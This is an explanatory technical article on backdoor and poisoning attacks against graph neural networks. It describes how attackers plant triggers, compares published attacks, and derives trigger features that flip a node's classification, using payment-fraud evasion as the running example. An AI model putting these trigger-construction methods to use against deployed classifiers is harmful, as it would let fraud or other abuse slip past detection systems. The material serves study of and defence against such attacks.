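# Inference-time backdoor attacks on graph neural networks after training triggers are removed

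## How graph neural networks classify nodes, and how a backdoor is planted and activated

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that exchange payments, or atoms joined by bonds. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the model. The attacker attaches a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training data along with a false label. The trained model then gives that label to any input that carries the trigger and handles all other inputs normally. The obvious defense is to find and delete the triggers in the training data before training the final model. The attacker can still attach triggers to inputs at test time, but whether the attack works then depends on what the final model has learned and how the attacker built the triggers.

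### From a graph to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and edges that each join two nodes. In the graphs considered here, every node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. For a paper in a citation network, the features might record which words occur in the text.

A GNN can label each node (node classification) or a whole graph (graph classification), and the same problem can often take either form. For fraud in Bitcoin payments, *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) used a single network of 5,664 transactions and had the model label each node as legitimate or illicit. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) instead used 658 small graphs, each made up of one transaction and those it exchanged money with, and had the model label each graph. Most later work on graph backdoor triggers and their removal concerns node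 classification.

The models in question work by message passing. Each layer of the network computes a new vector for every node from the node's current vector and those of its neighbours. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write the general form as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ at layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\phi$ combines vectors (for instance, by taking their mean), $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function.

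The version that recurs throughout the backdoor literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row for each node, and $H^{(0)} = X$, the original features. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, which links every node to itself so that its own features are included in the averaging. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of edges, counting the self-link as one. $W^{(l)}$ and $\sigma$ are as before; $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

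The two factors of $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ are the degree normalisation, and their effect is easier to see for one node at a time. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, write out the sum that node $i$ receives in the first layer, leaving aside the weights and the non-linearity:

$$\frac{x_i}{d_i} + \sum_{u \in N(i)} \frac{x_u}{\sqrt{d_i}\,\sqrt{d_u}}$$

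where $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$ and $d_u$ its degree. The first term is the node's own contribution, which arrives through the self-link. A neighbour with many edges therefore counts for less than a neighbour with few.

This weighting matters for security because an attacker's node can have more weight than the target's own features. Suppose an account has three neighbours, so its degree is 4 counting its self-loop, and each neighbour has degree 10. The account's own features enter the sum with weight 1/4 and each neighbour's with weight 1/√40, or about 0.16. An attacker then attaches a new node whose only other edge leads to a second new node. The account's degree rises to 5, and the weight of its own features falls to 0.20. The attached node has degree 3, so its features enter with weight 1/√15, or about 0.26. The attacker also chooses those features, including how large the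 numbers are.

A typical classifier stacks two such layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The softmax function turns each node's final scores into probabilities over the classes. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss on the labeled nodes. This loss is higher when the model gives the correct class a lower probability. In a network with $K$ layers (here, two), a node's prediction depends on nodes up to $K$ edges away, so anything an attacker adds must be within that distance to affect the prediction.

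Averaging over neighbours helps because many real graphs are homophilous. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this word to mean that nodes with similar features tend to share an edge. A closely related assumption, that connected nodes tend to have the same label, was already standard when Kipf and Welling wrote. Where it holds, a paper whose neighbours are all about databases is probably about databases too. An attacker can exploit this by attaching new neighbours to a node, but a new neighbour stands out if its features are very different from the node's.

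Kipf and Welling tested their model in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are already in the graph during training and only their labels are hidden. Most of the backdoor work uses the inductive setting, where the model trains on one graph and then classifies nodes that were not in it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a social network that has to label users who join after training. The nodes an attacker wants to target may not exist yet when the training data is poisoned, so a trigger tuned to one node is of little use. The attacker needs a trigger, or a procedure for making triggers, that works on nodes in general.

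### Planting and activating the backdoor

*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) mentions fraud detection in a transaction network as a likely target. Suppose a payment company trains a GNN to classify accounts as fraudulent or legitimate. The attacker wants certain fraudulent accounts to pass, so "legitimate" is the target class.

The attacker first picks a small set of accounts in the training graph and attaches a trigger to each. A trigger might be three newly opened accounts with invented details, which have some pattern of payments among themselves and one payment to the chosen account. In most attacks, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, a single edge joins the trigger to the chosen account, and cutting that edge defeats the attack. The attacker then ensures that the chosen accounts are labelled "legitimate".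 Dai and colleagues note that labels for malicious users often come from other users' reports, which an attacker can file. In their experiments, and in those of Zhang and Dai, the poisoned nodes come from the unlabelled part of the graph, so the attacker adds labels without having to overwrite true ones.

The company now trains its model in the ordinary way. Write $V_L$ for the honestly labelled nodes, $V_P$ for the poisoned nodes, $y_t$ for the target class, and $a(v_i, g_i)$ for node $v_i$ with trigger $g_i$ attached. Training then minimises

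$$\sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\left(f(v_i), y_i\right) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\left(f(a(v_i, g_i)), y_t\right)$$

where $f$ is the model and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. The company does not see two sums, only a list of labelled accounts. The poisoned accounts differ from one another in their own features and in their real neighbours. What they have in common is the trigger and the label, so a cheap way to reduce the second sum is to give the trigger's features a large weight in favour of "legitimate".

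After the model is deployed, the attacker activates the backdoor by opening three more accounts, giving them a trigger's features, and linking them to a fraudulent account that was never in the training graph. Message passing carries the trigger's features into that account's vector, and the model outputs "legitimate". Accounts without a trigger get much the same predictions as before.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker can read the training data but does not know which kind of GNN the victim will train. The attacker therefore designs triggers against a stand-in, called a surrogate model. More recent attacks also replace the fixed trigger with a trigger generator, a small neural network that takes a node's features and outputs a trigger for that node. The attacker keeps the generator outside the victim's system, so cleaning the training graph does not affect it.

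### How researchers measure an attack

Zhang, Jia and colleagues set out two goals for the attacker. Inputs with a trigger should receive the target class, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs should not suffer, because a visible drop could lead the victim to reject the model. Each goal has its own measure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of $m$ triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class:

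$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[f(a(v_j, g_j)) = y_t\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without triggers that the model classifies correctly. The vocabulary varies a little. Zhang, Jia and colleagues call this second quantity "backdoor accuracy" when the model is backdoored, and keep "clean accuracy" for a model that learned from clean data. They also compute ASR only on test graphs whose true label is something other than the target, so that an input which belonged to the target class all along cannot count as a success.

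Most later papers use the test protocol of Dai and colleagues, who set aside a random 20% of the nodes and train on the graph formed by the other 80%. They attach triggers to half of the held-out nodes to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and leave the rest clean to measure clean accuracy. Each trigger has at most three nodes. The surrogate model is a two-layer GCN. The victim models are a GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, each run five times, and the main results are averages over all fifteen runs. Zhang and Dai use this protocol too, and Liu and colleagues use the same split.

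Nearly all of these papers use two datasets, Cora and OGB-arxiv. Cora is a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 edges. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 dictionary words it contains. OGB-arxiv is a citation network of 169,343 computer-science papers in 40 classes, with about 1.17 million edges. Each paper's features are 128 numbers, an average of the embeddings (numerical representations) of the words in its title and abstract. In Zhang and Dai's tests, models trained without an attack reached a clean accuracy of about 84% on Cora and 66% on OGB-arxiv.

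The protocol leaves about 17,000 triggered test nodes on OGB-arxiv but only about 270 on Cora, where a single node changes the ASR of one run by almost 0.4 percentage points.

### Four attacks, 2020 to 2024

Papers from 2025 and 2026 tend to treat the same four attacks as standard. Liu and colleagues, for example, test their defence against exactly these four. Each attack was developed largely to fix weaknesses in the earlier ones.

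The subgraph-based attack of Zhang, Jia and colleagues, now usually called SBA, is the simplest. Its trigger is a random subgraph with a chosen number of nodes, in which each pair is joined with a fixed probability (the density). The original version, for graph classification, picked existing nodes at random and replaced the connections among them with the trigger's. With 5% of the training graphs poisoned and a trigger a fifth the size of an average graph, the ASR was between 75% and 82% on three datasets. Random subgraphs did better than ones built to resemble natural networks, and the researchers suspected that models learn to associate an unusual pattern with a label more easily. For node classification, later papers attach the random subgraph to a node as new nodes. The two variants, both fairly weak, copy the new nodes' features from real nodes (SBA-Samp) or draw them from a normal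 distribution fitted to real nodes (SBA-Gen).

Xi and colleagues' graph trojaning attack (GTA) introduced the trigger generator, which encodes a patch of the graph and its surroundings, then uses that encoding to compute the trigger's features and internal edges. Training alternates between adjusting the model to behave normally on clean inputs and adjusting the generator so that the model's internal representations of triggered inputs resemble those of the target class. On the Bitcoin transaction network, the ASR was 89.7%, compared with 52.1% and 68.6% for two variants that each used one fixed trigger for every input. In the original GTA, the attacker tampers with a pretrained model's parameters and then passes the model to the victim. The version used in later comparisons keeps the generator but instead poisons training data at randomly chosen nodes.

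Dai and colleagues found two weaknesses in this data-poisoning version. It needed many poisoned nodes: against GraphSAGE on OGB-arxiv the ASR was 37.4% with 80 of them and reached 94.8% only with 2,400. And because its triggers looked unlike their hosts, a defender could disable most of them by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. Their own attack, UGBA (unnoticeable graph backdoor attack), addresses both. To save on poisoned nodes, it trains a GCN, groups the resulting node vectors into clusters within each class other than the target, and scores each node by

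$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

where $h_v$ is the node's vector, $h_c$ the centre of its cluster, $\deg(v)$ its degree and $\lambda$ a weighting constant. The idea is to poison nodes that are typical of their cluster but have few edges, since a false label on a well-connected node would damage the predictions for its neighbours. (The paper's text has the attacker take the highest scores, though this reasoning calls for the lowest.) To hide the triggers, the generator's training includes a penalty whenever an edge inside the trigger, or the edge to the host, joins two nodes whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA reached an ASR of 96.6% with 160 poisoned nodes, about one in a thousand.

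Cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length. Zhang and Dai noticed that UGBA's generator took advantage of this by producing triggers that pointed the same way as their hosts but had abnormally large features, which made them easy for an outlier detector to find. Their attack, DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack), sets the generator against a detector during training:

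$$\min_{\theta_g} \max_{\theta_d} \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\left(1 - f_d(g)\right)$$

The detector $f_d$, with parameters $\theta_d$, estimates the probability that its input is a real node. The generator, with parameters $\theta_g$, is trained to produce triggers $g$ that the detector classifies as real. The set $V_s$ contains only typical real nodes, because if it included outliers, the generator could fool the detector by imitating them. The resulting triggers are in-distribution, meaning that their features resemble those of ordinary nodes.

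Such triggers were at first less effective, because an ordinary-looking pattern is harder for a model to detect and memorise. Zhang and Dai compensated by adding terms to the generator's loss. One pushes the surrogate's internal vectors for triggered nodes towards each other, another pushes them towards those of real nodes in the target class, and a weighting gives priority to nodes that are harder to attack. Because the second term pulls triggered nodes towards the target class, these triggers can sometimes mislead even a clean model.

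The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of the full attacks with no defence in place. The middle column comes from Dai and colleagues, and the other two come from Zhang and Dai.

| Attack | Cora, 10 poisoned nodes | OGB-arxiv, 160 poisoned nodes | OGB-arxiv, 565 poisoned nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 35.2 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| SBA-Gen | 45.3 | 11.3 | 43.4 |
| GTA | 91.6 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
| UGBA | 95.1 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
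| DPGBA | 96.7 | – | 95.1 |

In Zhang and Dai's two columns, clean accuracy always stayed within one percentage point of the unattacked model's, so all of these attacks meet the second goal and differ mainly in the first. The gap between the two OGB-arxiv columns is probably mostly due to different poisoning budgets, so comparing ASRs from different papers requires checking how many nodes each attacker poisoned.

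Liu and colleagues have since questioned how much the generators adapt triggers to each node. When they compared triggers on Cora, nearly all of those from GTA and DPGBA had collapsed into a single feature pattern within each method. UGBA's triggers varied more but were still far more alike than real nodes are. A DPGBA trigger can therefore look ordinary on its own but be detectable when many near-copies appear in the same graph.

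## What it means for an attack to survive the removal of its triggers

The success rates given so far come from attacks with triggers in both the training data and the test inputs. If the model responds to the trigger only because it saw triggers in training, these rates overstate how often the attack would succeed after the training triggers are removed. They also include some inputs that the model would have assigned to the target class without a trigger.

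### Four success rates and the lift

Zhang, Jia and colleagues separated these effects for graph classification. They trained one model on clean data and another on data with triggers, then tested both on the same graphs with and without triggers. Each cell below is the share of test graphs from outside the target class that the model assigned to that class.

| | No triggers on test inputs | Triggers on test inputs |
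|---|---|---|
| No triggers in training (clean model) | Baseline rate | Test-only ASR |
| Triggers in training (backdoored model) | Training-only rate | Full-attack ASR |

The lift of a test-only attack is the test-only ASR minus the baseline rate, in percentage points. With $f_c$ for the clean model and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ for the test inputs,

$$\text{lift} = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb{1}\left[f_c(a(v_j,g_j)) = y_t\right] - \mathbb{1}\left[f_c(v_j) = y_t\right]\Big)$$

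The baseline rate is usually above zero because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a clean model classifies 12% of fraudulent accounts as legitimate, and 30% once they carry a trigger. The test-only ASR is 30%, but the trigger adds only 18 points. This lift is a net figure and can be negative, because a trigger can also push some inputs out of the target class.

Results from Liu and colleagues illustrate the baseline. Their defence, SimGuard, removes triggers from both the training graph and the test graph. On Cora it left an ASR of 5.78% against SBA, GTA and UGBA alike, although these attacks build their triggers in quite different ways. Liu and colleagues attribute such remainders to nodes that a clean model would put in the target class anyway, and the identical figures fit that explanation. (Against DPGBA the remainder was 0.87%, perhaps because that test used different nodes or a different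 target class.)

Removing every training trigger moves the defender from the bottom row of the table to the top row, but the attacker can still add triggers at test time (the right-hand column). The test-only ASR therefore measures how much of the attack survives, and the lift is the part of that rate that the trigger causes. The full-attack ASR and the training-only rate both describe a model that the defender no longer uses. The training-only rate measures a side effect of poisoning, namely mistakes on inputs that carry no trigger.

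A different subtraction gives the value of planting the backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, studied image classifiers and defined $g(k)$ as the expected output on triggered inputs when exactly $k$ training examples carry the trigger. The output here is a score that rises as the model favours the attacker's label. If the attacker poisons $|P|$ examples, an effective backdoor is one for which

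$$g(|P|) - g(0)$$

is large. The term $g(0)$ corresponds to the test-only cell and $g(|P|)$ to the full attack. A trigger with an ASR of 95% on a backdoored model and 90% on a clean one would score poorly on this measure, yet it would be very dangerous after cleaning. The same function covers incomplete cleaning, which leaves $k$ somewhere between 0 and $|P|$. To estimate it, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and gave those images the attacker's label. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so that $k$ varied from model to model.

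A cleaned training set may differ from one that never contained triggers, because cleaning can also delete real data. Liu and colleagues tested a method that cuts edges between dissimilar nodes. It found every SBA trigger in Cora's training graph, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the nodes it flagged were triggers. A fair measurement of lift therefore uses the same cleaned model for both the baseline rate and the ASR.

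### Three ways an attack can survive

An attack most clearly survives when the defender removes every trigger and trains a new model from scratch, but that clean model still responds to the trigger. This can happen if the trigger's features already look like evidence for the target class.

Cleaning can also miss some triggers. The model may then learn the association from those that remain, and the attacker activates an ordinary backdoor that the defender wrongly believes is gone.

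The association may also come from a pretrained model. Developers often start from someone else's trained encoder, a network that turns nodes or graphs into vectors. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), a paper on defending GNNs, describes an attack called GCBA that can plant a backdoor in a graph encoder after pretraining. The defender's own data may then contain no triggers to remove.

A defender with a trusted clean dataset could train a new model on it from random initial weights and attach the same triggers at test time. If the ASR stays high, the trigger works on clean models. If it falls to about the baseline rate, the old model probably contained a planted association. A result in between would suggest that both contributed. Defenders often lack trusted data, however.

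### Whether it is still a backdoor attack

Arguably, a trigger that fools a clean model is no longer part of a backdoor attack. A backdoor is an association that a model learned because someone interfered with its training, and nobody interfered with the training of a clean model. An attacker who reuses a backdoor trigger to fool a clean model is carrying out an evasion attack, which means changing the inputs to a finished model.

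In standard terminology, an attack that still works after all its training triggers are removed is an evasion attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classify attacks by when they happen and what the attacker controls. Poisoning attacks interfere with training, for example by changing the training data, while evasion attacks change test inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor poisoning is the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data. Complete removal cancels the attacker's influence on training, and control of test inputs alone is enough only for evasion. Liu and colleagues also use the word "evasion" when they warn that removing training triggers is "insufficient" against an attacker whose triggers imitate neighbours typical of the target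 class.

The premise that a backdoor is learned fits most of the graph literature. *BadGraph* (2025), for example, defines a backdoor attack as a training-time attack that implants a hidden behaviour. The presence of triggers in the training data is not enough to implant one. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) examines clean-label attacks, in which the attacker cannot change labels and therefore attaches triggers only to nodes that already have the target label. Existing attacks had a low attack success rate (ASR) in this setting because the models did not learn to rely on the trigger. Presumably the nodes' own features already explained their labels well enough.

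Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, reject the premise. They define a backdoor by four properties, none of which concerns how the model came to have it:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- The trigger causes misclassification into the intended class.
- The same trigger, or the same rule for making triggers, works on most of the inputs that the attacker wants to change.
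- A person would still assign the triggered input to its original class.

By this definition, they found 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.8% of the validation images to the target class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) applies the term to models of program code.

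The other premise, that a clean model has learned no such association, also needs qualifying. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a normally trained classifier output "tennis ball", an association the model learned though nobody planted it. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, one cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. Similarly, a detector may flag a clean model because its natural weaknesses resemble a planted backdoor, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection.

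The argument therefore works only if "association" means "planted association". Whether an association was planted depends on the model's history, which often cannot be determined from the finished model. The definition of Tao and colleagues is probably more useful for auditing a downloaded model of unknown origin, but the historical definition is better for judging data cleaning, because cleaning can only undo what poisoning did. Many test-only attacks would not qualify even under the broader definition, since a trigger with a lift of 20 points does not work on most inputs. There is also little reason to expect graph triggers to match the 93.8% above, because Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the clean model and searches it for weaknesses, while a graph backdoor attacker usually has only a surrogate.

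### What the cause means for the defender

The cause of a backdoor determines which repairs can work, but the harm is the same whether the backdoor is natural or planted. When a fraudulent account passes as legitimate, a payment company loses the same money whatever the model's history. Tao and colleagues likewise say that natural and planted backdoors "can be equally exploited". This is a good reason to report the test-only ASR whenever one evaluates data cleaning.

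If a clean model responds to the trigger, more cleaning won't help, and retraining in the same way on the same data will probably reproduce the weakness. The defender has to train differently or screen inputs at test time. Vassilev and colleagues consider three defences against evasion attacks the most promising: adversarial training (adding misleading inputs with their correct labels to the training data), randomised smoothing (combining predictions on many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. For backdoors, they list largely different defences: cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and inspecting and repairing the model. These are sensible if cleaning missed some triggers. If the backdoor came with a pretrained model, the defender needs to repair or replace that model, and cleaning the data used for later training may not help.

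Tools designed for planted backdoors do not necessarily work on clean models. In tests by Tao and colleagues, existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. A defender who cannot tell why a model responds to a trigger would probably do best to start with test-time screening, because a filter that can recognise and remove the trigger works regardless of the reason.

### Triggers that occur naturally

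The two-by-two table depends on being able to tell whether training data contains triggers. Semantic backdoors complicate this, because their trigger already occurs in ordinary data. *A Semantic Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Dai, Xiong and Cao, 2023) uses a type of node as the trigger. One of its datasets, AIDS, contains 2,000 molecules labelled active or inactive, whose nodes are atoms of 38 types. In the paper's example, atom type 7 occurs in 42 molecules of the target class and 49 of the other class. The attacker relabels 40 of those 49 as the target class and changes nothing else. This raises the share of molecules with this atom that carry the target label from 46% to 90%.

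A molecule that naturally contains enough trigger atoms can activate the backdoor at test time without being modified. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) on such molecules was 99.9%.

Complete removal here has to mean correcting or discarding the relabelled molecules. Deleting every type-7 atom from the training data would be the wrong remedy, since the atoms are genuine and only the 40 labels are false. The top row of the table must therefore mean "no poisoned examples", even though the trigger pattern still occurs in the data.

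A molecule that naturally contains the trigger atom has no original version without it, so it is more useful to compare a clean model and a backdoored model on the same molecules. Dai, Xiong and Cao report only the backdoored model's attack success rate on them. On AIDS, a clean model was 98.8% accurate overall, so it probably puts few of these molecules in the target class. But on two other two-class datasets, where the attack success rate was also 99.9%, clean accuracy was only about 68% and 71%, so a clean model might already assign a substantial share of those triggered graphs to the target class.

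Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, poison training graphs without changing their labels. They choose a node type that has little importance in graphs outside the target class, so that the model sees few counterexamples, and replace randomly chosen nodes in some target-class graphs with nodes of this type. The defender would have to find the substituted nodes among natural ones of the same type. When they poisoned 3% of the AIDS training graphs, replacing one node in each, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.2%.

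Some atoms might work as triggers without any poisoning. In Dai, Xiong and Cao's counts for the AIDS dataset, atom type 8 occurs in 50 molecules of the target class and only 10 of the other class, although the target class makes up just a fifth of the dataset. A clean model could well learn to treat this atom as evidence for the target class, and an attacker who added it to test molecules would then shift some predictions toward that class. By the historical definition, this would be an evasion attack that exploits a real correlation, as in the tennis ball example. Data cleaning could not prevent it, because the atoms and labels are genuine.

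### Triggers that only cause mistakes

In a two-class task, a trigger can raise the ASR even if it contains no evidence for the target class. The test inputs all belong to the other class, so every mistake puts them in the target class, and the ASR equals the error rate. If the baseline ASR is 20% and a trigger disrupts the inputs so badly that the model guesses at random between the two classes, the ASR rises to 50%, a lift of 30 points.

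On their two-class Bitcoin and Twitter datasets, Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that triggers raised the clean model's rate by 11 and 5 points, respectively, which they attribute to lower accuracy. Inserting one of their triggers also overwrites part of the original graph.

This is still a success for the attacker, since the fraudulent transaction passes. But another disruption of similar size might have worked as well, so the lift is weak evidence that the trigger itself has any special effect on a clean model. A useful control would be to attach the same trigger to inputs that already belong to the target class. A trigger that favours that class should mostly leave them there, while one that only disrupts should push some of them out.

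With more classes, this problem is smaller but remains. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly across Cora's other six classes, only one in six would be assigned to the target class. Real models' mistakes are often spread less evenly. In COLLAB, a three-class dataset of researchers' collaboration networks, nearly half of the training graphs belonged to the target class, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that the models' mistakes were biased towards that class.

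With several classes, the ASR can also understate the harm. If a trigger changes a node's prediction from its true class to one that isn't the attacker's target, the ASR counts the attack as failed, even though the prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure how many triggered nodes a defence restores to the label the model gave them before the attack.

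## Why a clean model can respond to a trigger it never saw

A model trained without triggers still learns to use a node's neighbours as evidence about the node, and it cannot distinguish real neighbours from ones an attacker attached. Zhang and colleagues found in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* that triggers imitating the neighbours of target-class nodes misled a GCN on some nodes even when it was trained on clean data.

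### How neighbours determine the output

Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out how a GCN's output depends on the neighbourhood. They assume that a node's class determines two distributions, one for its features and one for the classes of its neighbours. For a single layer that averages the neighbours' features, with no non-linearity, the expected output for node $i$ is

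$$\mathbb{E}[h_i] = W\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D}_{y_i},\, x \sim \mathcal{F}_c}[x]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{y_i}$ is the mix of classes among the neighbours of nodes with label $y_i$, and $\mathcal{F}_c$ is the feature distribution of class $c$. All nodes of one class have the same expected output because they have the same mix of neighbours.

Suppose an attacker attaches $m$ new nodes to a node with $k$ neighbours, and gives them features typical of the target class's neighbours. Under plain averaging, the average of the neighbours' features moves a fraction $m/(k+m)$ of the way towards the target class, and passes the halfway point once the added nodes outnumber the real neighbours.

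The trigger has to resemble the *neighbours* of target-class nodes, which are not always in the target class. Ma and colleagues give the example of a graph in which every edge joins a blue node (feature 0) to an orange node (feature 1). Averaging each node's neighbours' features gives blue nodes the value 1 and orange nodes the value 0, so a classifier can separate them perfectly. To make an orange node look blue, an attacker would attach orange-like nodes to it. In a homophilous graph the distinction hardly matters, since most neighbours of target-class nodes also belong to the target class.

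### Solving for the trigger's features

Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that a suitable trigger always exists for a GNN with linear layers. The one-layer case with a single trigger node shows the idea. Let $i$ be a node that the clean model correctly assigns to the target class, and let $j$ be the host, the node that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Degrees count the self-link, as before. Node $i$ has the representation

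$$h_i = \sum_{t \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{d_i d_t}}$$

The attacker attaches a node $v$ to the host, which raises the host's degree from $d_j$ to $d_j + 1$. With $d_v$ for the degree of $v$ after the attack and $N(j)$ for the host's real neighbours, the host's new representation is

$$h'_j = \frac{x_j}{d_j+1} + \sum_{t \in N(j)} \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{(d_j+1)\,d_t}} + \frac{x_v}{\sqrt{(d_j+1)\,d_v}}$$

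Setting $h'_j = h_i$ and solving for the trigger's features gives

$$x_v = \sqrt{d_v}\left(\sqrt{d_j+1}\;h_i - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j+1}} - \sum_{t \in N(j)} \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{d_t}}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the evidence the host would need, and the other two subtract what the host already receives from itself and its real neighbours. The model computes class scores by multiplying the representation by a weight matrix, so two nodes with equal representations get equal scores whatever the weights are, and the attacker doesn't need to know them.

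The equation in Liu and colleagues' paper differs slightly because it keeps the old degree $d_j$ in the contributions of the host and its real neighbours, and uses $d_j + 1$ only for the trigger's contribution. This changes the value of $x_v$, but a solution still exists.

With two layers, the trigger's features can reach the host by two routes. They can move to the host in the first layer and stay there in the second, thanks to the host's self-link. Or they can stay at the trigger node in the first layer and move in the second. The combined weight of the two routes is

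$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v (d_j+1)}}\left(\frac{1}{d_j+1} + \frac{1}{d_v}\right)$$

If $z_i$ is the two-layer representation of node $i$, $r_j$ is everything host $j$ receives over two steps apart from the trigger's features, and $c$ is the total weight on those features, then the host's representation matches $z_i$ when $x_v = (z_i - r_j)/c$. This solution always exists because $c$ is positive. The same holds for any number of layers, since self-links guarantee at least one route with positive weight. If the trigger has several nodes, the attacker has more unknowns than equations and therefore many solutions.

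The argument closely follows an earlier proof by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. They asked whether an attacker who can only inject new nodes is as dangerous as one who can add edges between existing nodes. For each false edge between the host and an existing node $b$, they inject a node $w$ that connects to both, and choose its features so that the host's output is the same as with the false edge. In the one-layer case this requires

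$$x_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_b+1}}\; x_b$$

The factor is at most 1 because $b$ has at least one edge and a self-link. The injected features are a scaled-down copy of a real node's, so they stay within the range of the data. This result is weaker than Liu and colleagues' because a false edge may not be enough to change the prediction, but its trigger is far more realistic.

### A worked example

Suppose each node has a single feature, which is typically +1 in the target class and −1 in the other class. The model has one linear layer and assigns a node to the target class if its score is above zero. The host and its three neighbours each have feature −1 and degree 4, so the host's score is −1.

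The attacker attaches one trigger node, which has degree 2 (its self-link and its edge to the host). To bring the score up to zero, its feature has to be

$$x_v = \sqrt{2}\left(0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} + \frac{3}{2}\right) \approx 2.75$$

A target-class node whose neighbours also have feature +1 has a score of +1. Matching that score requires a trigger feature of about 5.92. (The printed version of the equation gives 6.32, which would produce a score of about 1.13.) A single trigger node can therefore succeed, but only if its feature is much larger than that of a typical target-class node.

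If features can't exceed 1, one trigger node raises the score only to −0.55, so the attacker has to attach more than one. The table shows the score for different numbers of trigger nodes, each with feature 1 and its own edge to the host. The right-hand column gives the score with two linear layers, assuming that the nodes two steps from the host also have feature −1 and degree 4.

| Trigger nodes | Score, one layer | Score, two layers |
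|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.55 | −0.71 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| 3 | +0.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | +0.34 | −0.20 |
| 5 | +0.57 | −0.08 |
| 6 | +0.77 | +0.02 |

Three trigger nodes are enough with one layer, but two layers require six because the second layer brings in the host's real neighbourhood again, and by then the trigger nodes have absorbed some of the host's own −1. Joining the trigger nodes to one another reduces the number only from six to five. Without the cap, a single trigger node would need a feature of about 4.19 to bring the two-layer score to zero.

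### Which nodes are hard to flip

The more real neighbours a host has, the more evidence the trigger must cancel. In the one-layer example, each extra neighbour raises the feature value that a lone trigger node needs by about 0.7. With capped features, a host with 4 neighbours (about the average in Cora) would need 4 trigger nodes, and a host with 14 (about the average in OGB-arxiv) would need 11. Neighbours with many edges are easier to cancel, because a GCN gives them less weight. If the host's three neighbours had degree 16 instead of 4, two trigger nodes would be enough. The same weighting applies to trigger nodes, so attackers have a reason to give them few edges.

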